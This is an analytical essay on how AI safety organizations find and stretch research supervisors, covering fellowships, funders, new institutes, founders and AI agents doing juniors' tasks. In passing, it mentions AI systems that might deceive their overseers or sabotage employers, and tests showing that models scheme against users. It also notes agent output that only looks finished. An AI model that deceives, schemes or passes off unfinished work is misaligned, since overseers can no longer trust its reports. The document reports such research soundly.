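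More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. If each fellow meets a mentor for an hour a week, which is only a guess, Anthropic spends about 17 mentor hours per fellow and 49 per hire. That is little time for the chance to watch someone work for four months, and the fellows also do research. Other organizations benefit because many of the remaining fellows go on to full-time safety work elsewhere.

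Anthropic's figures for research output are harder to interpret. The advertisement for the mid-2026 cohorts said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers, while the later announcement says that over 65% of all fellows have published work. The lower figure may mean that supervision suffered as the programme grew. It could also be lower because recent fellows have had less time to publish, or because some fellows have produced papers but not published them. The programme has also broadened. The January 2027 cohort has tracks in economics and policy and in making AI systems run faster, as well as in safety and security, according to the University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2026).

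### People managers at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind instead splits supervision between people managers, who are responsible for a worker's goals, performance and career, and research leads. An engineer there can get advice about a promotion from a people manager and about an experiment from a research lead. This lets DeepMind choose people managers who would be poor at setting a research agenda, and research leads who dislike management.

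The MATS interviewer who estimated the value of a manager saw this as a way to relax the requirements for managers, and said several growing technical organizations had done something similar. The interviewer predicted that Anthropic would also restructure if a shortage of managers seriously limited its growth. The prediction is plausible, because an employer that cannot find people with two rare skills has a reason to split the job. But it came from an outsider in 2024, and Anthropic's published descriptions of its fellowship do not show whether its permanent teams have changed.

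FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, has advertised two jobs that divide the work in a similar way. The *Head of Engineering (Research)* would spend 90% of their time building and managing the technical team and 10% on engineering. They would help FAR.AI grow from 15 technical staff in three groups to 30 in five, which would raise the average group size from five to six. The *Research Lead* (2026) would set a research direction, mentor technical staff and still run some experiments.

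The jobs of research lead and people manager overlap, since the research lead also builds and leads a team. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, because a people manager who cannot judge an experiment has to ask the research lead whether an engineer is doing well. To answer, the lead has to look closely at the engineer's work.

### How to save a research lead's time

Splitting off people management is one of several ways these organizations can get more from a research lead:

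| Method | Example | What the lead no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate people managers | Google DeepMind | Performance reviews and career advice |
| Shared code and tools | Anthropic fellows released software for tracing a model's internal steps | Help each engineer build the same tool |
| Standard experiments | Redwood based its first control study on an existing set of programming problems | Design and explain a new test for every project |
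| Intermediate leads | Stastny leads a team at Redwood | Answer daily questions and check early results |
| Pairs | Neel Nanda's MATS fellows work in twos | Scope and follow a separate project for each person |

To see how these savings combine, suppose a research lead has 18 hours a week for a team and each engineer needs three of those hours (the numbers are invented). Half an hour goes to goals and career advice, an hour to planning, half an hour to code, and an hour to choosing experiments and judging results.

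| Arrangement | Lead's hours per engineer | Engineers per lead |
|---|---|---|
| The lead does everything | 3 | 6 |
| A people manager takes over careers and planning | 1.5 | 12 |
| Shared tools also halve the time spent on code | 1.25 | 14 |
| Engineers also work in pairs, which halves the time spent on research direction | 0.75 | 24 |

The lead can now direct four times as many engineers, but someone still has to find projects for them. Twenty-four engineers working in pairs need 12 projects at a time. If each project lasts 12 weeks, the lead has to find a new one every week. If finding one takes 16 hours, that adds 16 hours a week and nearly doubles the lead's work. Many researchers could not think of a good new project every week however much time they had.

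Standard experiments help the lead find projects because a new project can change one part of an old one. If this halved the time needed to find a project, the lead would spend eight hours a week finding projects instead of 16. Intermediate leads can help more if they can find projects themselves. If they only pass on instructions, the lead has fewer meetings but still has to come up with just as many ideas.

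### What these arrangements cost

Experts have to spend time building shared tools before the tools save any. Greenblatt wrote the code for Redwood's first control study in long files whose parts he had to run in a particular order. This suited him because he can keep many things in his head at once, but Shlegeris found the code hard to work with. Tidying it up would have slowed Greenblatt down but made it easier for others to help. He may have made the right choice for a project with two or three people, but a team of 20 could not work that way.

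A flawed standard experiment also wastes the time of everyone who uses it. Shlegeris built the first version of the test for Redwood's follow-up study, and its flaws caused problems for the researchers until the team eventually improved it. He had not realized how important it was to get the test right before assigning many people to work on it. Brooks's programmers at IBM had the same trouble with their specifications, on a far larger scale.

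Extra layers of leads can delay feedback. If an engineer reports on Monday to an intermediate lead who meets the research lead on Friday, the engineer may spend most of a week on an experiment the research lead would have stopped at once. Intermediate leads avoid this delay only if they can make such decisions themselves. Engineers working in pairs catch some mistakes sooner, but two beginners may share the same misunderstanding.

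Engineers who always receive well-defined tasks may never learn to choose research questions, the same risk that fellows with ready-made projects face. Larger teams could then run more experiments now without training future leads any faster.

A large team with one research lead also depends heavily on that person's judgement. When Redwood's leaders lost confidence in interpretability, several people they had hired to work on it left. A team with several leads can keep some projects going when one of them changes their mind or takes another job. But leads need to be able to choose their own research questions, and engineers don't practise this when someone else chooses the questions for them, which is the easiest way to keep many engineers productive.

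## The UK's Alignment Project: recruiting established research groups

A funder can recruit university research groups that already have supervisors, rather than train newcomers one at a time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on a large scale with the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control.

### The first 60 grants

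AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. In its *Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), it said it needed researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before." OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later and brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

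AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average comes to about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing power and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

An average grant pays for a few people rather than a whole department. If a researcher costs £90,000 a year including overheads, the grant pays for five years of one person's work. The four Canadian projects receive up to $165,000 a year each (Justine Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

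Some of the money went to groups that already worked on safety, such as LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Other grants went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who study how to make AI training more predictable. AISI didn't say in its announcement how many of the 60 groups were new to alignment, the number that matters most for the supply of supervisors.

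### Turning a safety problem into a mathematical one

AISI divided its research agenda by academic field, so that a cryptographer or an economist could start from familiar questions. *Our priority research areas* advises applicants to go straight to their own subject. AISI also said it had deliberately chosen areas the safety community underrated.

One problem on the agenda is how people can supervise an AI that is much more capable than they are. Someone who can't follow a system's argument can't tell whether to reward the system for it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* restates this for researchers who study how much computing different problems require:

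| In AI safety | In complexity theory |
|---|---|
| A person, or a weaker AI that people trust | A verifier with limited computing time |
| A more capable AI that might deceive them | A powerful prover that the verifier doesn't trust |
| The way they question the AI | A protocol with fixed rules |
| Training that makes honesty the AI's best strategy | An equilibrium in which the prover's claims are correct |
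| How often the supervision fails | A bound on the error |

Complexity theorists have studied such exchanges for decades. In a standard classroom example, a colour-blind man wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. He shows them to a friend, hides them behind his back and randomly decides whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who sees a difference will always be right. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The man can therefore check for a difference he can't see without trusting his friend.

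AISI then lists smaller problems, several of which concern prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which one AI makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. AISI suspects that such an algorithm is necessary, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. A complexity theorist could start on this without having trained a language model, and could divide it among her students. AISI has done some of the scoping that a mentor would do for a beginner, and a researcher like this can do the rest.

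The hard part is making sure that a theorem applies to real AI systems. Prover-estimator debate, for example, relies on independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an AI offers ten arguments, each with a 20% chance of misleading a judge. All ten will mislead the judge about once in ten million times if the judge's errors are independent, but 20% of the time if the arguments all exploit the same bias. AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated, so researchers need to study real judges as well as prove theorems.

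UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* has a similar example. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know what a worker might do should offer a linear contract, such as a fixed share of the output. His result assumes that the worker can't do anything that would severely harm the employer, such as sabotage. AISI doesn't want to assume this about an AI, so it asks economists to find the best arrangement when severe harm is possible. An economist new to alignment might well have kept Carroll's assumption.

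### What the grants demand of AISI's experts

AISI planned to sift the first applications in one week. At half an hour each, 800 applications would have occupied ten people full-time that week. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" before expert reviewers judged them.

AISI hasn't said how many hours this took, so the estimate here is rough. If the sponsors spent four hours on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals and the reviewers another five, the total with sifting would be about 1,300 hours, or 22 per grant. If an AISI researcher also advises each group for an hour a month over two years, that rises to 46 hours per grant, or about nine for each year of a researcher's work. A pair of Neel Nanda's fellows takes 34 hours of expert time over 12 weeks, or about 74 hours for each year of a researcher's work.

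If these guesses are right, the grants use about an eighth as much of the field's expert time, because the professors do the weekly supervision. The estimate leaves out the work of writing the agenda, much of which AISI could reuse in later rounds.

AISI may not get to do so soon. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, which AISI expected to open that summer. The project's website now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants. Several members of the fund's team, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left in 2026 to start a new organization. Whether or not their departure caused the change, a fund that saves supervisors' time still depends on a few people who can write the questions and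 judge the proposals.

### Resolution

Irving's organization, Resolution, is a nonprofit looking for stronger reasons to expect an AI to be safe before anyone builds it. Researchers from AISI's Alignment Team founded it with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses advanced geometry to study how AI models learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A handful of research directors will set the direction of their own areas and hire for them.

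Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution has a safeguard against the organization growing more slowly than its budget. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well the organization hires and how much computing it needs. A small part of the base is for grants to researchers elsewhere.

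Most of Resolution's founders already worked on safety, so it has mostly moved existing supervisors rather than adding new ones. Daniel Murfet is a partial exception, because he had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution admits it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new organizations. It also doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentorship. Its founders argue that experts in one building will combine their ideas much faster than separate groups that compare notes every six months. That could make existing experts more productive, but it wouldn't train new ones.

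By October 2026 Resolution had translated Hironaka's famous theorem on the resolution of singularities into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The theorem shows how to replace a shape with sharp points or crossings with a smooth one, and Timaeus's theory of learning relies on it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan, which the agents then carried out in about a week for roughly $135,000. Resolution has since used the result to extend Timaeus's theory. This was quick for a new organization, but it is groundwork, and nobody has yet shown that it makes an AI system safer.

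### Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) is a better test of whether the field can borrow supervisors. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he announced that he would be MAISI's scientific director. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build advanced AI.

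The institute plans to start by teaching them what others have already worked out. It will run seminars and working groups, and will skip peer review when that would slow publication, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The first full semester begins in January 2027, so there are no results to judge yet. Tsimerman has been making the case to the public, most recently in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026).

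The effect on the field will depend mainly on what the professors work on after they return home. Suppose half of 30 visitors keep working on safety and each assigns two doctoral students to it. The field would gain 15 supervisors and 30 juniors from one semester. In the hypothetical field of 100 supervisors that trains 33 new ones a year, those 15 would raise growth that year from 33% to 48%. The safety field would gain very little if the visitors went back to number theory.

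Established researchers already seem interested in working on AI safety. When the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* brought mathematicians together for six weeks in late 2025, its organizers wrote that many wanted to contribute but had no clear way to start.

### Vannevar Bush and the case for asking directly

AISI mostly waited for researchers to apply. *Industrializing a small field*, published on August 2, 2026, argues that funders should go and find them. It calls the usual approach, in which the funder puts an application form on a website, "pull". The "push" approach is active grantmaking, in which the funder finds established researchers who do closely related work and asks what it would take for them to switch.

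The author gives the example of two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who developed the idea of a "covert adversary", one who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid getting caught. Researchers who study how to verify compliance with AI agreements have adopted the idea. The author found no public sign that any safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to do more of this work, though funders could have approached them privately. The author concedes that the Alignment Project funds cryptographers, but counts only one grant explicitly for verification.

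The historical model is American physics in the Second World War. British scientists worked out that an atomic bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not tons, and sent a report to the head of the American uranium committee, who locked it in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States to press people in person. *Industrializing a small field* gives most of the credit for what followed to Vannevar Bush, an engineer who got authority and money from President Roosevelt and then personally recruited a handful of senior academics to mobilize the rest.

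The comparison is weaker than it looks. Bush had a president's backing during a world war, while a charity can offer only money and a good argument. Today's funders also compete with AI companies for researchers, and even Tsimerman went to OpenAI first. More importantly, nuclear physicists already knew the relevant science, and the British report had given them a fairly definite target. Tsimerman says of AI that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence." Money and authority can move a whole profession onto a problem it knows how to approach, but they may achieve much less when nobody agrees on what to try.

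Bush's recruiting method is more useful as a model. The four men named in the post were the presidents of MIT and Harvard, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, and the graduate dean at Caltech. They knew which scientists were good, so Bush didn't have to judge every physicist himself. A safety funder could similarly ask a respected complexity theorist to choose ten others. AISI had already done something like this in 2025, when it organized an invitation-only conference in London, partly to attract theorists who had never worked on safety (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

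### Borrowed supervisors and relabelled projects

A professor new to AI safety can teach a student to write a sound proof but may not know which proofs would help. At first she needs supervision herself, though probably less than a beginner does. She may also bring a skill that the field lacks, such as choosing good definitions, which Resolution's founders think may be the hardest part of mathematics. Cryptographers have turned vague ideas such as secrecy into definitions precise enough to build on. RESI, an institute led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, wants to do the same for AI safety, and if it succeeds, newcomers will help set the field's research questions.

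Professors may also relabel work they would have done anyway. Silverstein had already helped develop the training method that her project will test. Whether the method is fast enough for large models would interest even AI developers who don't care about safety. Only the later part of the project, on steering a model away from misaligned solutions, is clearly about alignment. The project may still be good, since the method has to work before anyone can use it to steer a model. Bergemann and Morris fit the fund well, partly because AISI's agenda cites their earlier research, but some of their project seems new. They will study what happens when designers can choose what an agent remembers and forgets, which isn't possible with people.

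To judge how much difference a grant made, a funder could check whether the group is still working on safety two years after the money runs out, and whether its students stay in the field. This is a better test than asking applicants what they would do without the grant, because they have a reason to exaggerate its effect. AISI announced its grants in February 2026, so it will be some time before anyone can check whether the groups and students have stayed.

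Judging the results also takes two kinds of expert. Other complexity theorists can check whether a proof about debate is correct, but people who understand AI risk have to decide whether it matters, and they disagree. In a public debate with Irving in August 2026, which gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that neither today's institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligent AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They might agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether a funder should pay for another one.

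## Apollo Research and the case for founding more organizations

If existing organizations can't take people in any faster, the field might still grow by founding new ones. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is a useful case because its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, publicly argued for this while hiring his first staff.

### From a personal grant to an organization

Hobbhahn was doing a doctorate in machine learning in 2022 when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant for safety research on the side. He told Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving that the grant ended his worries about money and a stable career, and she published his account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. In early 2023 he paused the doctorate to join MATS. There he had time to develop a research agenda, and he found some of his first colleagues. He thinks Apollo would not exist without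 MATS.

Apollo's 2023 launch announcement named eight starting members, several of whom had worked together before. Another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, acted as fiscal sponsor, hosting Apollo legally until it could operate independently. According to Manifund's funding page *Apollo Research*, the starting capital was about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. By comparison, Redwood Research had started with $10 million.

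Some people worried that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo answered that several of its staff had already supervised others, and that its research was limited only by the number of experiments it could run. It also said it could pause after one hiring round if it had overreached. By this account Apollo was short of money rather than supervisors, but it was asking for donations and so had a reason to say this.

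Apollo predicted that it would have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it got the funding. Apollo Research (2024) reported on its first anniversary that it had grown from seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months, a pace that would triple an organization's staff in a year. New staff were typically ready to work on its main projects within one or two weeks. Apollo's choice of hires probably contributed as much to this short ramp-up as its training did.

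Apollo's leaders ran short of time mainly because they had to raise money. They lost candidates to industry because they couldn't match salaries or make firm offers quickly. In the following six months they hired five more people, all first choices, but Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that fundraising was still taking leaders away from technical work and management. A shortage of money can therefore cause a shortage of supervision, in which case a larger grant relieves both.

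The leaders also made scoping mistakes. They tried to invent a new interpretability method in about nine months and moved to large models before they were sure it worked on small ones. The results were mostly negative. Another project, which was meant to show how ordinary training could make a model deceptive, was far too big, so they cut it to a small part of the original question. For nine months they had no official advisers, which they later called a mistake.

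Redwood's founders had made similar errors two years earlier. Apollo didn't shrink afterwards, perhaps because it had chosen its agenda before it hired, or because it never had enough money to hire 30 people at once.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. Investors now pay for a separate team that builds tools to monitor coding agents, while donors still support some of the research and governance work. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office, aimed to have more than ten by the end of the year, and planned to open another office in Washington. In November Apollo announced a four-month pilot in which six evaluators would study OpenAI's models during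 training, testing and internal use.

### Hobbhahn's argument

Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, argued that the field was wasting capable people because its organizations weren't growing fast enough to employ them. Apollo's first hiring round was still open, but he thought its applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organizations. He admitted that he was biased, having just founded one.

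He guessed that there were twice as many suitable people as places if he counted only those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. His estimate partly supports the supervision claim, since most people in the larger group could contribute only if somebody taught them. Apollo, whose recruits were useful within two weeks, was hiring from the smaller group.

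Hobbhahn considered several objections:

| Objection | His answer |
|---|---|
| The field lacks research agendas, not organizations | A new group can repeat or extend other people's work for a year and develop its own ideas later |
| It lacks mentors | Many fairly junior people would make good mentors, and many good mentors have jobs where they teach few newcomers |
| It lacks operations staff | He had worried about this before founding Apollo, but found plenty of good candidates and outside help |
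| A new organization might speed up dangerous AI | Funders can choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and a small group can't afford to train the most advanced models |
| Only a few exceptional people matter | Nobody can reliably pick them in advance, and they get more done with a team |

His most relevant answer, about mentors, was that people could learn to supervise by running a small group, even if they made many mistakes at first. He also thought failures would do little harm, because most of the staff would otherwise have contributed nothing and could look for work elsewhere. Apollo's first two years fit this view fairly well. Its leaders misjudged several projects, but they also tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and showed that several advanced models could scheme against their users in tests.

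He wanted the field to grow much faster, tenfold every two years, or about 216% a year. In the hypothetical field of 100 supervisors, where growth is a twelfth of the span of control, that rate would require about 26 juniors per supervisor. Even tenfold growth every four years would require about nine. New organizations would not change these numbers unless they raised the number of supervisors.

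One reader who replied to Hobbhahn was the kind of person he had in mind, an experienced machine learning engineer who had led a team and had been rejected by safety organizations for a year and a half. The engineer said he had enough ideas to keep a handful of employees busy, and later added that the discussion had led him to a good job.

Another reader, from a small research group called Cadenza Labs, once thought it was better to expand existing organizations, which already have managers and administrators. After talking to people at some of them, the reader concluded that growth was harder than it looked, because large organizations are difficult to coordinate and slow to change direction.

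Conditions have improved since 2023. Hobbhahn hoped that at least half of MATS fellows would one day find jobs straight after the programme. Most MATS alumni now work in the field, although some may have taken longer to find a job.

### Kidd and Bergal on founders

Two years later, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status than people who build organizations, so potential founders choose research. He also thought the cautious, theoretical people most worried about AI were seldom the kind who start companies. He recommended more publicity for founders, incubators to train them, and calls for proposals aimed at new organizations. He acknowledged that being a founder gave him a conflict of interest.

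Kidd also said that funders had held back young organizations, sometimes deliberately, and that this discouraged others from making ambitious plans. He gave no examples. Open Philanthropy did warn Redwood against growing too fast, but Redwood's chief executive later agreed with the warning. Kidd accepts that restraint can be right in particular cases.

Some of the restraint came from a lack of staff. In a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ajeya Cotra wrote that in September 2023 she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She had put off an open call for proposals because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. New organizations with young founders also tended to cause complications that academic grants did not, so she set a higher bar for them.

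In 2026, Bergal argued that many of the people whom organizations such as Apollo, Redwood and METR were then hiring would do more good by founding, or helping to start, organizations that bring in and train others. She reasoned that a person who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles their own contribution. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 career survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organization that her team funded among their four main influences, though she warns that knowing who was asking may have affected their answers.

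Whether the friend doubles the contribution depends on what is scarce. If a new programme only produces more applicants, the 100 supervisors in the model still have room for the same number of juniors. The projects Bergal would like to see include retreats for university students, which mostly add juniors, and programmes for mid-career professionals, some of whom could supervise within a year or two. The programmes for professionals are far more valuable if the field is mainly limited by a shortage of supervision.

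Buck Shlegeris of Redwood told Bergal that he didn't know how many of these new hires could found such an organization, but that those who could should strongly consider it. He thought MATS had been at least competitive with Redwood at increasing the amount of safety research. Good leaders are scarce for this work too. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that runs fellowships and workshops, was looking for a new chief executive when Bergal wrote.

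Recruiting people can also backfire. A commenter on Kidd's post helped run recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020. His clearest effect on any participant was that one left an unrelated job to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

### Incubators and Project Tailwind

An incubator helps people find co-founders, advice and first funding. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes a programme in which participants test how well they work together, meet experienced mentors and present their plans to a circle of donors. Its organizers hoped that at least 30% of the organizations in their pilot would each raise more than $1 million within a year, according to Manifund's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*. It isn't clear whether that happened. Catalyze Impact has presented groups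 including Luthien, which builds AI control tools for practical use, and Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks.

Another incubator, Halcyon Futures, has a longer record. Kidd credits it with helping to launch seven organizations, including Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong was much more pessimistic about these organizations and offered to bet on how a panel would judge them after five years.

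Would-be founders seem plentiful. A new two-week programme for finding co-founders got funding in late November 2026, before anyone had designed it. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) reports that the first two days brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. Within days, however, the organizers had 30 strong participants and were turning good people away. They found recruiting and vetting the hardest part.

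Coefficient Giving launched a much larger effort, Project Tailwind, in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and pitch days. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
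| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and expand over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Start with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organization |

Founders submit a proposal, and those with promising ones get a short pitch meeting and then a quick decision. This is a big change from 2023, when Cotra couldn't run an open call. But staff still can't answer everyone, and they automatically filter out proposals that are off topic or seem to be written by AI. Coefficient Giving hasn't announced any results from this call, its first for founders.

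### What founding can cost

Habryka agreed with Kidd that many more people should found organizations. But he said that anyone who only wants a larger field could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take in a great many people, though he thinks the consequences are often bad. The arithmetic supports his point about size, since a team of 60 that grows by half adds 30 people, as many as six new organizations of five. Kidd replied that a great founder would still add more by starting a new research group or training programme.

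Habryka's deeper worry was about judgement, because a safety organization can do useless work for years without finding out, whereas a business with a bad product loses customers. He therefore wanted founders who had their own understanding of the problem and had shown it in writing. Without that, he expected many young founders to end up selling AI companies training tasks that make models more capable. Kidd knew of only two companies selling such tasks that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka answered that selling these tasks had only recently become profitable and that many more such companies would follow.

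Apollo faces a milder version of this pressure now that it has investors and a product. It has reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put the mission first, and will add a second such seat if the board grows to six.

Neel Nanda also recommends founding an organization only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly make hard judgements and usually have no mentor to consult. He thought most attempts to start interpretability organizations were doomed. Kidd replied that people learn to found organizations by doing it, and that Nanda had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. But a new mentor can try the work with a few fellows for three months, whereas a new founder has to find salaries for a whole team.

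Every new organization also needs someone to raise money, hire staff and deal with its board. Suppose the leaders of ten eight-person organizations each spend ten hours a week on this work, while the leader of one 80-person organization spends 20. Together, the leaders of the small organizations spend 80 more hours a week, which would be enough to supervise about 27 junior staff for three hours each.

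Starting a new team inside an existing organization can save some of this time. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post preferred this because many independent groups would create more chances for leaks and conflict. Coefficient Giving also invites proposals for such teams under Project Tailwind, and advises founders to talk first to anyone already working on the problem.

### When founding adds a supervisor

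The hypothetical field of 100 supervisors, each with four juniors, shows when a new organization adds capacity and when it only moves it. Suppose ten senior people found organizations at the start of the year:

| Who the founders are | Supervisors | Juniors | Supervisors a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds anything | 100 | 400 | 133 |
| Ten people who weren't supervising, with four juniors each | 110 | 440 | 147 |
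| The same ten, with time for only two juniors each | 110 | 420 | 145 |
| Ten existing supervisors, with four juniors each | 100 | 400 | 133 |
| Ten existing supervisors, with time for only two each | 100 | 380 | 132 |
| The same, but their old employers promote ten others to take their places | 110 | 420 | 145 |

Founders who weren't already supervising people put the field 10% ahead, which is about four months of growth at the starting rate. They add capacity even if fundraising halves the number of people they can direct. Founders who were already supervising add no capacity and may reduce the total, unless someone capable was available to take their old job. Founding also helps if the person would otherwise have left the field.

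Hobbhahn belongs in the second or third row, since he went from being a doctoral student and MATS fellow to running a team. The engineer who answered his post could have done the same. The gain is real only if such people can direct research well enough for their juniors to learn from it. The model is built on the assumption that they can, but Nanda doubts this in many cases.

Project Tailwind could produce either result. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. If an engineer who works alone on a commercial product did so, the field would gain a new supervisor. If the head of a company's safety team did so, they would leave behind juniors who still need someone to direct them.

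## AI agents in place of junior staff

AI agents can now do many of the tasks that research leads used to give juniors, such as writing code for an experiment or watching for problems while a model trains. Whether this saves the leads time depends on how much of the agents' work they have to check.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents worked without human help to complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

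OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. The figures also leave out work that researchers did not give to agents.

Suppose a research lead gives agents ten three-hour tasks in the morning. Four or five come back finished. The others have stalled, gone in the wrong direction or produced something that only looks finished, and she can't tell which until she checks. She can leave most of the monitoring to agents, but if she asks for serving code she should expect to step in three times out of four. She spends much of her day writing instructions, reading results and rescuing failed tasks, and has few long stretches to think.

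OpenAI's researchers already work somewhat like this. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who did nothing but check them would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, about the number of subordinates Graicunas thought a manager could handle. This is less common elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that each week just over 10% of all users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once.

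### Time saved and time spent

The best evidence that agents free experts' time comes from OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to improve its systems instead. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help. In Garicano's terms, people now solve more problems without a specialist, so each specialist can support more people.

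The same report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had required somebody to intervene at least once, and that agents did very little high-level planning. In the November interviews, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Even so, the median respondent to a survey of 101 people said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

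More agent work doesn't necessarily mean more research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charts show about eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. Computing power may be the limit on experiments, in which case freeing more of a lead's time would not produce many more.

Agents could either save a lead's time or use it up. In the following example, all the numbers except the success rates are invented. A lead has four juniors, who together complete 40 three-hour tasks a week. Each junior needs three hours of the lead's time, one for choosing experiments and judging results, and two for career advice, planning and code.

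If agents do the 40 tasks instead, she still has to choose the experiments and judge the results. She also spends three minutes writing instructions for each task, six minutes checking each result and 15 minutes fixing each failure.

| Who does the 40 tasks | Choosing experiments and judging results | Directing juniors | Instructing and checking agents | Fixing failures | Lead's hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
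| Four juniors | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Agents that succeed 25% of the time | 4 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Agents that succeed 46% of the time | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Agents that succeed 79% of the time | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Two juniors who run agents that succeed 46% of the time | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

On these assumptions, agents save the lead's time only if they succeed at more than 80% of tasks. If checking took three minutes instead of six, the threshold would be 60%.

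The last arrangement takes the least of the lead's time. The two juniors spend 11.4 hours in total instructing the agents, checking them and fixing the failures, and the lead rechecks one result in four. This leaves the juniors plenty of time to run more tasks. If each spent 30 hours a week running agents, they could complete about 210 tasks, but the lead would need about 21 hours a week just to choose experiments and judge results.

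### Why somebody has to check

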